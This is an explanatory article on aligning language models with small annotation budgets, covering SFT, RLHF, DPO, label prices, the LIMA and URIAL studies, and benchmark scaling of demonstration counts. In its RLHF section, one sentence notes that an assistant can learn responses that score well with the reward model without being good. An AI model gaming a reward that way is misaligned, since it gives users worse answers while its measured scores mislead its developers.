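# Aligning language models with small annotation budgets

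## How language models learn from human labels, and what labels cost

Developers first train a large language model to predict the next word in a vast collection of documents. The resulting base model continues whatever text a user types, so it may respond to a question by answering it or by adding more questions of the same kind. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. The standard method uses two kinds of data from people. A demonstration is a prompt with a good response for the model to imitate. A preference pair is two responses to the same prompt, with a label marking the better one. The largest developers spend millions of dollars on such data. A university group, a hospital or a small company may be able to afford a few thousand items, and many researchers have studied how well a model can be aligned on a budget of that size.

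### From base model to assistant

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually comes first. Training raises the probability π(y|x) that the model gives to each demonstration's response y after its prompt x, by minimizing −log π(y|x) averaged over all the demonstrations. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, gives reasons to continue training after SFT: good demonstrations are expensive, qualities such as tone or harmlessness have no single correct answer to copy, and a person who could not write an ideal reply can often tell which of two replies is better.

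To train on such choices, developers need a link between choices and numbers. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that every response has a hidden score r(x, y), and that the chance of a person preferring response A to response B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = σ( r(x, A) − r(x, B) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

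If two responses have equal scores, an annotator has a 50% chance of preferring either one. If the scores differ by 1, the chance of preferring the higher-scoring response is 1 / (1 + 0.37), or 73%, and if they differ by 3, it is 95%. Adding ten points to every score does not change these probabilities, so preference pairs can determine only the differences between scores. The model also allows for disagreement among annotators, since at a difference of 1 the predicted share of labels favouring the lower-scoring response is 27%.

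Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses this model in two steps. Developers first train a reward model to give scores that make the recorded preferences as probable as possible. The reward model is typically a language model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. Then the assistant generates responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the assistant towards responses with higher scores. Because the scores are only estimates, an assistant that changes enough during training can produce responses that score well without being good. RLHF therefore subtracts from the score a penalty that grows as the assistant's output probabilities move away from those of a reference model, normally the model produced by SFT.

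Direct preference optimization (DPO), which dates from 2023, does without the separate reward model. The RLHF objective has a known best solution, in which the probability of each response is its reference probability multiplied by e^(r/β). Turning that equation round expresses the score r through the two models' probabilities, plus a term that depends only on the prompt and cancels when one score is subtracted from another. Putting the result into the Bradley–Terry formula gives the DPO loss for one pair, here in a lightly simplified version of the notation of Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*:

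loss = −log σ( β [ log( π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x) ) − log( π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x) ) ] )

The prompt is x, the preferred response is y⁺, and the rejected one is y⁻. The model being trained is π, and π₀ is the frozen reference model. The function σ is the same as before, and β is a positive number that controls how close training keeps the model to the reference. The expression in square brackets measures how much more the preferred response has gained in probability, relative to the reference, than the rejected one.

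At the start of training the two models are identical, so the bracket is zero and the loss is 0.69. With β at 0.1, a common setting, the bracket has to reach 10 before the model implies a 73% preference for y⁺. By then, the odds of y⁺ against y⁻ have risen about 22,000-fold. If each response is 200 tokens (word fragments) long and the two share the change equally, the probability of each token changes by only about 2.5% on average. Pairs that the model still ranks in the wrong order influence each update the most.

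The best split between demonstrations and preference pairs depends on the size of the budget. In *Balancing the Budget*, Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025) carried out more than a thousand training runs on models with fewer than ten billion parameters, dividing budgets of 100 to 20,000 examples between the two. Below 1,000 examples, demonstrations alone did best. Above that, the best share of preference pairs grew with the budget. On summarization, helpfulness and grade-school maths, 5,000 examples with a quarter of them demonstrations did as well as 20,000 with three quarters. DPO applied directly to a base model did badly, especially in maths, where base models often gave an answer without any working. Using less than a tenth of the budget for demonstrations before DPO improved results on maths tests by 15–20%. These comparisons treat all examples as equally expensive, but real prices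 may differ.

### On-policy and off-policy responses

The two responses in a preference pair may come from the model being trained or from another source. Researchers in reinforcement learning call the model being trained the "policy", and a response is on-policy if that model wrote it. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, which shares its title with the survey, distinguishes a strict and a looser sense of the term. In the strict sense, the response must come from the latest version of the model. In the looser sense, common in work on preference data, it can also come from a recent checkpoint or a closely related model. All other responses are off-policy, including those in public datasets that pool the output of many models.

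Models differ in their phrasing and typical mistakes, so a label on another model's response may concern something the model in training would never write. On-policy labels can also become outdated, because each round of training changes what the model produces. Demonstrations are largely unaffected, since SFT trains the model to copy a given text whoever wrote it. The simplest form of DPO uses a fixed set of pairs, so its labels are not updated as the model changes. RLHF always generates fresh responses in its second step, but the reward model that scores them may have learned from much older ones.

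### What a label costs

Developers of leading models seldom disclose what they pay annotators, as Raghavendra and colleagues point out, so prices have to be pieced together from different sources. Demonstrations are the hardest to price. Raghavendra and colleagues use a figure of $0.50 to $1.00 each, which comes from a 2021 estimate. The people who wrote prompts and responses for *NorEval* (2025), a Norwegian benchmark, earned $20 to $21 an hour. Assuming a prompt and response take 15 minutes to write, the pair costs about $5. In *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, Zhu and Kang estimate that a high-quality expert example costs about $100, though they say they could be wrong by a factor of ten.

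*Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes et al., 2026) uses a price of $1.30 for an ordinary comparison, derived from the crowdworker bill for a 2022 dataset. Lambert puts the 2026 price at $1 or more, and sometimes over $10 per prompt. Labels for *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a project that trained reward models, cost $0.10 to $0.70 and took between ten seconds and five minutes. Reading time probably explains much of the difference in price. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), annotators took 419 seconds to choose between two long answers to a difficult question, which would cost $2.33 at $20 an hour.

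Experts can compare two pieces of work quickly. In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 51 lawyers assessed AI-written legal work, and the median comparison took 1.92 minutes. The study values the lawyers' time at $125 an hour for those recruited through a data company and $1,000 for those at large law firms, so a comparison of median length is worth $4 or $32. These figures don't reflect how long the slower cases took. Across all 3,069 judgements, about half of which were slower rubric scores, the average value was nearly $16. Ten licensed physicians working on *ProMedical* (2026) were paid $4 per pair, but each pair took them about half an hour, so they earned about $8 an hour. At the lower of the two lawyers' rates, the same half hour would cost $62.50.

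Labels from an AI model usually cost a cent or two at most. Banerjee and colleagues paid $0.0102 for a helpfulness pair and $0.0194 for a summarization pair, including the cost of generating the text and collecting 32 votes per pair from a judge model. Simple classification costs even less. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), GPT-5.2 labelled 25,974 TikTok comments for $28, about a tenth of a cent each, compared with 8.3 cents for a human label. The cost also depends heavily on the model. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) estimates $0.36 per example for GPT-5.2 Pro, close to what the study paid crowdworkers, and at most $0.0025 for a model run on the researchers' own machines.

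| Item | Price each | Number for $10,000 | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary written demonstration | about $5 | 2,000 | wage in *NorEval*, assuming 15 minutes |
| Expert demonstration | about $100 | 100 | estimate by Zhu and Kang |
| Ordinary comparison | $1.30 | 7,700 | Banerjee and colleagues |
| Expert comparison | $4 to $32 | 310 to 2,500 | median time in Yang and colleagues |
| AI-labelled pair | $0.01 to $0.02 | 515,000 to 980,000 | Banerjee and colleagues |

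A team with $10,000 will rely on crowdwork platforms, its own staff or volunteers rather than the big data vendors. Lambert describes a vendor contract of about $500,000, delivered over six weeks, as a smaller one, and warns buyers to expect to discard a larger share of the early batches than of later ones. Small teams also lose some labels to annotator training and mistakes.

The table gives the number of labels that $10,000 buys, but not how much they improve a model. Banerjee and colleagues measured the improvement by spending equal sums on human-labelled and AI-labelled pairs and training three models of seven to eight billion parameters on each. A judge model compared the trained models' responses with reference responses from existing human-labelled datasets. Most of the improvement from AI-labelled pairs came within the first few hundred dollars, and then performance levelled off.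 Human labels overtook AI labels on helpfulness for two of the three models, but only at $13,000. They never did so on summarization, where the best win rates for Llama-3.1-8B were 72% with AI labels and 59% with human labels.

Training on a small number of human labels could make a model worse. Qwen-2.5-7B won 41% of summarization comparisons before any training, 20% after training on 230 human-labelled pairs ($300), and 42% only after training on 6,000 ($7,800). Varying the assumed price of a human label between $1.00 and $1.60 did not change the overall pattern. A model judged the comparisons, which may have favoured the AI labels, but two of the paper's authors checked 50 comparisons per task and agreed with the judge about as often as they agreed with each other.

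### Three bills and four ways to economize

The three costs of alignment are human labels, generating and scoring responses, and training the model. Training is usually a minor cost for a small team. Raghavendra and colleagues, who used small models and trained only a small set of added weights, considered it negligible compared with the cost of annotation. For SkyRL-SQL, a model that writes database queries, Zhu and Kang compare $360 of computing with 600 expert annotations that they value at $60,000. However, the $360 covers only the final run, and finding a good recipe takes many runs. The experiments of Banerjee and colleagues, for example, used about 9,650 GPU hours.

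The cost of generating and scoring data is easier to overlook. Banerjee and colleagues spent $16 on writing the conversations for their helpfulness data and $1,053 on judging the 105,882 pairs that remained after filtering. *OpenCUA* (2025), a project on AI agents that operate computers, paid people about $20,000 to demonstrate 22,000 tasks, or 91 cents each, then spent another 60 cents per task to have a model write out the reasoning behind the steps.

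A method can therefore reduce one cost while raising another. In the text-span study, annotators also marked the passages they disliked, which raised the time per comparison from 419 to 455 seconds but yielded an average of 10.4 training pairs instead of one. Inexpensive model calls supplied the rest of the material. Because the pairs from one reading are not independent opinions, the gain in information is smaller than the gain in pairs. When a study reports that its method is several times more efficient, the first thing to check is which of the three costs it counted.

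Researchers have tried four main ways of stretching the human part of the budget:

- Curation spends it on a small, carefully chosen set of demonstrations, as with LIMA, a 2023 model trained on about a thousand.
- Filtering starts from a large pool of existing examples and keeps those that an automatic score rates highly.
- Active selection picks out, before anyone has labelled them, the prompts or pairs whose labels should teach the model most.
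- On-policy labelling spends the labels on the model's own recent responses.

### How studies measure success

The most direct test asks human raters to compare two models' responses to the same prompts. The result is usually summarized as a win rate, the share of prompts on which raters prefer one model's response. A win rate depends as much on the responses used for comparison as on the model. For example, 59% against responses that people had already picked as the better of two is a stronger result than 59% against an untrained base model.

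A judge model can replace human raters. It reads the prompt and both responses and picks one, usually with the order shuffled so that position does not bias the result. This makes large tests affordable. Banerjee and colleagues, for example, used 2,048 prompts to test each model they trained.

Benchmarks measure a model's accuracy against a fixed criterion, rather than whether its responses are preferred to an opponent's. GSM8K consists of grade-school maths problems with known answers. IFEval consists of instructions that a program can check, similar to Lambert's example of a poem in which every sentence must begin with the letter g.

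Simulated annotators are used earlier, because they also supply the training labels. A model replaces the human labeller, so researchers can repeat an experiment with many labelling strategies at little cost. They then count how many simulated labels each strategy needs to reach a given score, and compare that number with a random baseline, which spends the same budget on items picked at random. The score often comes from the same simulated annotator.

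## Preference studies of models trained on about a thousand examples

The best-known evidence for curating a small set of demonstrations comes from one model, LIMA ("Less Is More for Alignment"). Zhou, Liu and colleagues at Meta and three universities (2023) fine-tuned a large base model on exactly 1,000 examples, without preference pairs, and asked people to compare its responses with those of the leading assistants of the day. They concluded that a model learns almost everything it knows during pretraining and needs only a little more data to become a good assistant.

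### How the researchers chose the examples

The demonstrations came from public websites, an existing dataset and the researchers themselves.

| Source | Examples | Average response length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange, science and technology sites | 200 | 523 |
| Stack Exchange, other sites | 200 | 530 |
| wikiHow articles | 200 | 1,811 |
| Stories and poems from Reddit's r/WritingPrompts | 150 | 274 |
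| Super-Natural Instructions, a dataset of language tasks | 50 | 92 |
| Written by the paper's authors | 200 | 334 |

The researchers wanted varied prompts but responses in one consistent style. From Stack Exchange, where users vote on answers, they took top answers with a score of at least 10. They discarded any that were shorter than 1,200 characters or longer than 4,096, used the first person, or referred to other answers. They picked Reddit examples by hand because the most popular replies there are often jokes. In the answers they wrote themselves, they usually acknowledged the question before answering it. Thirteen of their prompts called for a full or partial refusal.

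Four fifths of the responses already existed, and most of the human work went into choosing and cleaning those and writing the rest. Zhou and colleagues described this work as demanding and hard to scale.

The researchers trained the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model for 15 passes through the data. Developers often decide when to stop by watching perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text held back from training. Here perplexity got worse while the responses got better, so the researchers read responses to 50 extra prompts and picked a version by hand from between the fifth and tenth passes. The figure of 1,000 examples does not include these judgements.

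### The human study and its ties

The test used 300 new prompts, 230 written by a second group of the paper's authors and 70 taken from Reddit's r/AskReddit. Each model gave one response per prompt. Crowd workers saw LIMA's response beside another model's and chose the better one, or said neither was significantly better.

Zhou and colleagues compared LIMA with GPT-4, Claude, Google's Bard, DaVinci003 (an OpenAI model trained with RLHF) and a version of Alpaca. They trained this Alpaca themselves, from the same LLaMA base model as LIMA, on 52,000 examples written by an OpenAI model. The paper's summary reports that LIMA's response was equal or preferred in 43% of cases against GPT-4, 58% against Bard and 65% against DaVinci003. The full results of the human study list ties separately, and the last column, calculated from those results, excludes ties.

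| Opponent | LIMA preferred | Tie | Opponent preferred | LIMA equal or preferred | LIMA's share without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 18% | 25% | 57% | 43% | 24% |
| Claude | 24% | 22% | 54% | 46% | 31% |
| Bard | 33% | 25% | 42% | 58% | 44% |
| DaVinci003 | 44% | 21% | 35% | 65% | 56% |
| Alpaca 65B | 53% | 21% | 26% | 74% | 67% |

An "equal or preferred" rate counts every tie in LIMA's favor. If ties are counted for the opponent instead, GPT-4 scores 82% against LIMA and Bard scores 67%. LIMA and Bard tied on a quarter of prompts, and two equally good models with that tie rate would each score 62.5%. LIMA's 58% against Bard is therefore a narrow loss, despite being above 50%. Ties with DaVinci003 were slightly less common, so an even match would give each model 60.5%, and LIMA's 65% is a narrow win.

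LIMA's narrow lead over DaVinci003 and Bard's narrow lead over LIMA could both be due to chance. On 300 prompts, LIMA won about 132 comparisons with DaVinci003 and lost about 105. If each prompt received one label, two equally good models would produce a gap at least that wide about 8% of the time. Bard's lead over LIMA is about as uncertain. LIMA's results against GPT-4, Claude and Alpaca are much clearer.

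The Decoder reported in *Meta's new LIMA language model reaches GPT-4 level* that people preferred LIMA's answers to GPT-4's 43% of the time. That figure includes ties, and people preferred LIMA's answers 18% of the time.

Ties also affect how reliable the raters appear. Zhou and colleagues measured agreement on 50 comparisons, giving one point when two annotators chose the same label and half a point when only one of them chose a tie. Pairs of crowd workers scored 82%, and crowd workers paired with GPT-4 scored 78%. Two annotators who labelled at random, choosing each label as often as it occurred in the DaVinci003 comparison, would score about 53% under the same rule. Both scores are well above chance, but the 82% includes half points, so it overstates how often two crowd workers chose the same label.

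The researchers also graded 50 of LIMA's responses themselves. They judged 25 excellent and 19 adequate, and found that six failed to do what the prompt asked.

### Which features of the data mattered

Zhou and colleagues trained models with 7 billion parameters on different datasets to find out why so few examples had worked. They used at least 2,000 examples because training models of this size on 1,000 was less stable. GPT-3.5 Turbo graded five responses to each test prompt for helpfulness, on a scale from 1 to 6.

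In *LIMA*, training on quality-filtered rather than unfiltered Stack Exchange answers raised the average score from 3.33 to 3.83. A model trained on wikiHow, where the articles are good but every prompt is a "how to" question, scored 3.49. *LIMA* attributes the gap between the wikiHow and filtered Stack Exchange models to Stack Exchange's more varied prompts, but acknowledges that the two websites differ in other ways too.

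Increasing the filtered Stack Exchange set from 2,000 to 32,000 examples barely changed the score, which stayed at roughly 3.8 to 3.9. All the added examples came from the same source and passed the same filters, so the result is a reason to stop collecting more of the same material, but it does not show what effect 30,000 examples of other kinds would have had.

A separate experiment found that adding 30 dialogues to LIMA's training data improved the 65B model's performance in longer conversations. The original data contained no conversations longer than one exchange, and in six of ten live chats with the researchers, the model lost track of the instructions within three exchanges. The researchers then wrote 10 dialogues, adapted another 20 from Stack Exchange comments, and trained the base model again on all 1,030 examples. The share of turns they graded excellent rose from 45.2% to 76.1%,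 and failures fell from 15 of 42 turns to 1 of 46.

Six examples with unusual formatting requirements had a similar effect. After training on them, the model could write a marketing plan with a prescribed set of sections, although none of its training examples was a marketing plan. The evidence is a couple of sample outputs rather than a measured rate. The dialogue test is also small, and the model's developers graded it, but the drop in failures is large enough that it is unlikely to be due to chance.

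### From style to a small budget

Zhou and colleagues explained these results with the superficial alignment hypothesis. As they first stated it, a model's knowledge and capabilities are "learnt almost entirely during pretraining", while alignment teaches the model which of the formats it has seen to use with users. They inferred that if alignment is mostly about style, a rather small set of examples should tune a model "sufficiently".

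The corollary also assumes that a model can learn the style of a good assistant from few examples. That style includes knowing when to ask a question back, how to lay out a table and how to apply a correction from three turns earlier. LIMA needed separate examples for conversation and for structured documents. Each addition was small, but the total number of examples needed depends on how many such habits users expect and how reliably the model must show them. The corollary also sets no threshold for "sufficiently", and a model that fails on 12% of prompts may be good enough for a research demonstration but far too unreliable for a hospital.

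The human study does not establish the hypothesis either. It showed that people often liked the responses of a model trained on 1,000 examples. But Zhou and colleagues did not measure what the model knew before and after fine-tuning, so they had no direct evidence about where its knowledge came from.

### Comparing base and aligned models token by token

Later in 2023, *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) provided more direct evidence by comparing base models with their aligned versions one token at a time. The aligned model first answered a question, always choosing its most probable next token. At each position in the answer, the researchers then gave the base model the question and the answer so far, and checked where it ranked the aligned model's next token.

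Across 1,000 questions, the token chosen by the chat version of Llama-2-7B was also the base model's first choice at 77.7% of positions, and among its top three at 92.2%. Two other pairs of models gave similar results. At the remaining positions, the tokens often concerned style or caution, such as "Thank", "However" and "cannot". Tokens for names and facts mostly matched. The differences were largest at the start of a response and shrank as it went on.

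These percentages overstate how similar the two models are in use. The base model always continued a text that the aligned model had begun, so it never had to produce a good opening itself. In a 200-token response, the remaining 7.8% is about 16 positions, and the token at a single position can determine the rest of the response. For example, "cannot" after "I" leads to a refusal.

If the base model mainly lacks a good opening and a suitable format, a prompt might supply both. Lin and colleagues tested this with URIAL, a fixed prompt of about 1,000 tokens that leaves the model's weights unchanged. It contains general instructions and three sample questions with carefully styled answers. Most of these answers open warmly, list numbered points and close with a friendly summary.

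GPT-4 graded responses to 800 ordinary prompts from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth and engagement, and ChatGPT graded 200 more for safety. Averaged over all six qualities, Mistral-7B with URIAL scored 4.63, against 4.44 for its official fine-tuned version. Llama-2-70B with URIAL scored 4.74, against 4.67 for the chat version trained with RLHF. The weaker Llama-2-7B scored slightly lower with URIAL than its chat version did, 4.33 against 4.47.

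In a human test on 100 prompts, 71% of the Mistral comparisons and 75% of the Llama-2-70B comparisons ended in ties. URIAL won 20% of its comparisons with Mistral's fine-tuned version and lost 9%. If ties are counted with wins, as in the summary of the LIMA study, URIAL was equal or preferred in 91% of these comparisons and the fine-tuned version in 80%. The criteria may also have helped URIAL, because they included engagement and the sample answers were written to be engaging. Lin and colleagues expected that coding, mathematics and interactive agents might still require fine-tuning.

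### Later tests of prompting against fine-tuning

*Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) tested URIAL on more base models, including GPT-4's base model, using MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations that a GPT-4 judge scores from 1 to 10. The table gives some of the results, with the first-turn score before the second-turn score.

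| Model family | Base model with URIAL | Official fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 7.49 / 5.86 | 7.31 / 6.39 |
| Llama-2-70B | 7.61 / 6.61 | 7.37 / 7.03 |
| Llama-3-8B | 6.84 / 4.65 | 8.29 / 7.42 |
| Llama-3-70B | 7.71 / 5.09 | 8.96 / 8.51 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 / 5.04 | 8.96 / 9.03 |

URIAL beat fine-tuning only on the first turn, and only for Mistral-7B-v0.1 and Llama-2-70B, both of which Lin and colleagues had used in their own experiments. It scored lower on both turns for the other three models in the table, with a second-turn gap of about four points for GPT-4. The official fine-tuned versions used far more data and often preference training, so these results don't show how URIAL compares with fine-tuning on a small set of demonstrations.

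Some of URIAL's success had little to do with its examples. Lin and colleagues had set their models to choose the most probable token each time and to avoid repetition. Under similar settings, the base version of Mistral-7B-v0.2 scored 6.61 on the first turn with no examples, compared with 7.00 with URIAL. This supports the idea that base models can already follow many instructions, but it also means that the three examples account for less of URIAL's performance.

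Zhao and colleagues also tested whether the examples in a prompt convey only a style. With six correctly matched questions and answers, Llama-3.1-8B scored 7.81 on the first turn. When they replaced each answer with one to a different question of the same type, so that the style still fitted, the score fell to 5.49, below the 6.25 the model reached with no examples. Answers to questions of another type lowered it further, to 4.36. A fitting style therefore helped, but not enough to make up for the wrong content.

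The most useful comparison for a team with a small budget gave prompting and fine-tuning the same demonstrations, from 3 to 4,000. On first turns, the two methods did about equally well for Mistral-7B-v0.2 up to 50 examples, after which fine-tuning continued to improve. Llama-3.1-8B did better with prompting from 3 to 30 examples, and fine-tuning needed 2,000 to 4,000 examples to catch up with the best prompt.

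Fine-tuning was clearly better on second turns for both models, although all the demonstrations were single exchanges. Adding examples to the prompt pushed second-turn scores below those of the base model. Rewriting URIAL's three examples as two-turn conversations partly reversed this drop, raising the second-turn score of Llama-3.1-8B from 5.31 to 6.44.

A team with a few dozen good demonstrations should therefore try them in a prompt before paying for training, unless its users will hold longer conversations. The model must process the prompt with every request, which adds computation. Fine-tuning gave steady gains up to 4,000 examples, whereas Zhou and colleagues found a plateau from 2,000 upwards. The two experiments used different data, models and graders, so their results do not directly contradict each other, but the plateau does not appear to be general.

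### Objections to the evaluation of LIMA

Zhou and colleagues reported no results on standard benchmarks, although their hypothesis concerns knowledge and capabilities, which benchmarks measure more directly than preference studies do. A benchmark of short answers measures little of how well a model gives advice or writes a letter, but this limitation only justifies adding a preference study, not leaving benchmarks out. *LIMIT* (2023) notes the same limitation in traditional benchmarks, and so scored models trained on LIMA's examples both on benchmarks and with a GPT-4 judge.

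The test prompts were not fully independent of the training data either. One group of authors wrote the training prompts and another wrote the test prompts, but according to a footnote in the paper, the groups had "significant contact" beforehand, which left shared assumptions visible in the data. Of the 50 test prompts the researchers analysed, 43 resembled a training example in format.

To address the concern that its test prompts resembled the training data, "LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" also tested the model on 20 prompts with no close counterpart in that data. Of LIMA's responses, 45% were excellent and 20% failed, compared with 50% and 12% in the original sample. Twenty prompts are enough to rule out a collapse on unfamiliar requests, but not a substantial drop. The 70 Reddit prompts in the human study came from outside the research group, but they made up less than a quarter of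 the study's prompts.

The experiments on diversity, quality and quantity used GPT-3.5 Turbo, a weak grader by later standards, with instructions that rewarded layout. A response could earn the top score only by "explicitly using headings, bullet points, or numbered lists", and an insightful answer without a clear structure earned a 5. Part of the half-point gain from filtering may therefore reflect tidier responses. If the grader overlooked factual errors, it could also have missed real improvements between 2,000 and 32,000 examples. These problems are less likely to explain the advantage of varied prompts. wikiHow's articles are full of headings and steps, so the instructions should have favoured the model trained on them, yet it scored lower than the model trained on filtered Stack Exchange.

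### Raters and style

The most serious doubt concerns the human raters. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned base models of up to 13 billion parameters on people's conversations with ChatGPT. About 70 crowd workers then compared these models with ChatGPT on 255 prompts, and rated roughly 70% of the best model's responses as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

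Benchmark results were very different. On Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, the 13B base model scored 20, the model trained on ChatGPT conversations scored 15, and ChatGPT scored 31. Accuracy also did not improve on the other benchmarks, which covered general knowledge and coding.

Style, by contrast, changed quickly. GPT-4 rated 57% of the base model's outputs as authoritative in tone. After training on 20 million tokens of conversation, the share was 99%, about the same as ChatGPT's. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the base model did so 13% of the time, and the model with the most training did so 81% of the time. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that raters without expertise or much time can mistake a confident, well-organized answer for a correct one. Their GPT-4 judge showed the same trends as the crowd workers. GPT-4 and the raters in the LIMA study may therefore have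 shared the same bias, which makes their agreement weak evidence that the raters were right.

Length may have a similar influence. *A Simple but Tough-to-Beat Baseline for Instruction Fine-Tuning* compared a model trained on the 1,000 longest of Alpaca's 52,000 responses with one trained on *LIMA*'s curated examples. A GPT-4 judge preferred the first model in 46.3% of comparisons and the second in 28.3%, with the rest tied. Results were almost the same with PaLM 2 as the judge. Long responses may be better training data, or judges may simply favor the kind of answers a model learns to give from them, and win rates alone cannot distinguish these explanations.

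The ChatGPT experiment undermines the use of raters' preferences as evidence that a model is as capable as its rival, but it does not refute the superficial alignment hypothesis. If anything, it supports the hypothesis's claim about pretraining, since a large amount of fine-tuning data added no measurable knowledge. Gudibande and colleagues also see pretraining as the main source of a model's abilities. They did find that 6,000 short factual questions and answers raised the 13B model's score on Natural Questions from 20 to 27, though the model may mostly have learned to answer briefly.

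A preference study can show which responses people choose on a particular set of prompts, and that may be what a team needs to know about tone, clarity or whether a letter suits its purpose. It can't detect errors that the raters miss, and Gudibande and colleagues recommend using expert raters and harder prompts. It also can't separate the effects of differences in the training data. LIMA clearly beat Alpaca, for instance, but it was trained on 51,000 fewer examples and on answers written by humans instead of a machine.

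Better evaluation has to come out of the same small budget as training. A team needs about 780 comparisons that do not end in a tie to have an 80% chance of detecting that a model wins 55% of them. If a fifth of comparisons are ties, that takes around 1,000 prompts. At $1.30 per ordinary comparison, the figure Banerjee and colleagues use, the test would cost about $1,300. Raters who can check the facts would cost more.

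## Benchmark experiments that vary the number of training examples

Benchmarks with known answers can show whether a model trained on a thousand examples solves problems better or only presents its answers better, which preference studies could not. Training the same model on 100, 1,000 and 10,000 examples then shows how performance changes with each increase in the annotation budget. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx, 2024) reports this experiment on base models from the Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral families.

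The experiments covered four skills: solving grade-school maths problems (GSM8K), programming, following instructions that a program can check (IFEval), and answering "multihop" questions, where one fact is needed to find the next. A typical multihop question asks which government post was held by the actress who played a certain film role, so the model must first work out who she was. The training sets grew in steps from 100 to 10,000 demonstrations, except where the data ran out first, at 7,500 for maths and 2,700 for multihop questions.

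### What ten times the data buys

Accuracy rose with the number of examples along a power law:

P = a · D^(1/b)

The fitted curve is P = a × D^(1/b), where P is the accuracy in percent, D is the number of demonstrations, and a and b are constants fitted separately for each model and skill. The larger b is, the less extra data helps. For Llama-3-8B on maths, a is 19.47 and b is 7.66, so ten times the data multiplies accuracy by 10^(1/7.66), or 1.35, and doubling the accuracy takes about 200 times the data. The curve gives 36% at 100 demonstrations, 48% at 1,000 and 65% at 10,000.

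Going from 1,000 to 10,000 examples adds more percentage points than going from 100 to 1,000, but each point costs far more. At $5 per demonstration, the price estimated earlier for ordinary written ones, a point costs about $2,700 in the larger step and about $360 in the smaller one.

The return also depends on the skill. These are the results for Llama-3-8B:

| Skill | b | Accuracy multiplied by, for ten times the data |
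|---|---|---|
| Maths | 7.66 | 1.35 |
| Multihop questions | 7.77 | 1.34 |
| Checkable instructions, trained on Conifer | 11.90 | 1.21 |
| Checkable instructions, trained on Dolly | 21.12 | 1.12 |
| Programming | 23.43 | 1.10 |

The two rows for checkable instructions use the same test but different training data. Conifer's prompts combine many constraints, much as the test does. Dolly consists mostly of plain requests, such as how to take up running, and adding more of them helped little.

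The choice of base model mattered at least as much as the number of examples. With 1,000 maths demonstrations, the fitted curves give 48% for Llama-3-8B, 33% for Mistral-7B and 15% for Llama-2-7B. In a separate set of fits, Llama-3-70B reaches 69% with 1,000 examples, while the 8B version reaches 64% with 10,000. A team with few labels but ample computing power could therefore gain more from a larger model than from a larger dataset. However, the researchers could do only a few training runs at 70 billion parameters.

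The formula summarises results at four or five dataset sizes per curve, and other slowly rising curves might fit them as well. A second fit for Llama-3-8B on maths gave a b of 7.28 instead of 7.66. The formula must also break down eventually, since it predicts 100% accuracy at about 280,000 examples. It is safest for short extrapolations. For example, a team can train on 100, 300 and 1,000 examples and estimate whether the next 1,000 are worth buying.

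### LIMA's examples against a thousand maths problems

Raghavendra and colleagues also held the number of examples fixed and changed their content. They trained one copy of Llama-3-8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and others on 1,000 examples of a single skill. They measured accuracy and also used GPT-4o to choose between the models' responses, with the judging instructions from the LIMA study.

| Test | Accuracy, LIMA's data | Accuracy, task data | Judge preferred LIMA-trained model | Judge preferred task-trained model |
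|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths (GSM8K) | 14.7% | 46.5% | 84.4% | 0.24% |
| Multihop questions | 21% | 36% | 20% | 57% |

On maths, the judge overwhelmingly preferred the model that was right a third as often as the other. That model solved only 14.7% of the problems, so the judge must have preferred a wrong answer at least 70% of the time. In many of those cases both answers were wrong, but the figures imply that the judge chose a wrong answer over a correct one on at least 16% of the problems.

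The reason is probably presentation. Models trained on the maths examples learned a terse format of sub-questions, calculations and a final number after a row of hash signs, while models trained on LIMA's examples learned to write like a helpful assistant. The judge's preferences agreed with the accuracy scores on multihop questions, so judge models do not always fail in this way. A team could test its own judge for this failure on a few hundred problems with known answers.

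The task-trained models had one advantage in the comparison, because their training examples came from the same datasets as the test questions and showed the expected form of answer. The result is also not evidence against small budgets in themselves, since both models had 1,000 examples and the one whose examples matched the task scored three times as high on maths.

### Format, reasoning and new facts

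To find out what models learn from extra examples, Raghavendra and colleagues collected the wrong answers that Llama-3 models gave after training on 0, 100, 1,000 and all of the training examples. GPT-4o then checked each answer for formatting and reasoning errors and, in maths, arithmetic errors. Formatting errors fell sharply with the first 100 examples and then levelled off, while reasoning and arithmetic errors kept falling up to the full dataset.

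The paper supports this with correlations from the maths experiments, where the total number of mistakes tracked reasoning errors with an r² of 0.98 and formatting errors with an r² of 0.93. These figures add little, since they rest on a handful of training levels and the correlation with formatting errors is almost as strong. The different shapes of the two curves are better evidence, and they suggest that the superficial alignment hypothesis is right about format, which took about 100 examples to learn, but wrong if it implies that performance stops improving there.

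A third experiment tested whether fine-tuning can add knowledge. The researchers compiled 100 news events from after March 2023, when Llama-3-8B's pretraining data ended, and wrote two questions about each. A direct question asked for the fact itself, such as which artist had Spotify's most streamed song of 2023. A multihop question asked for a fact one step removed from it, such as who that artist's father is. They compared the base model with a copy trained to answer multihop questions about older facts only.

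| Source of the new facts | Base model: direct / multihop | Model trained on multihop reasoning: direct / multihop |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 / 12 | 32 / 27 |
| Fine-tuning on the events | 65 / 37 | 81 / 55 |
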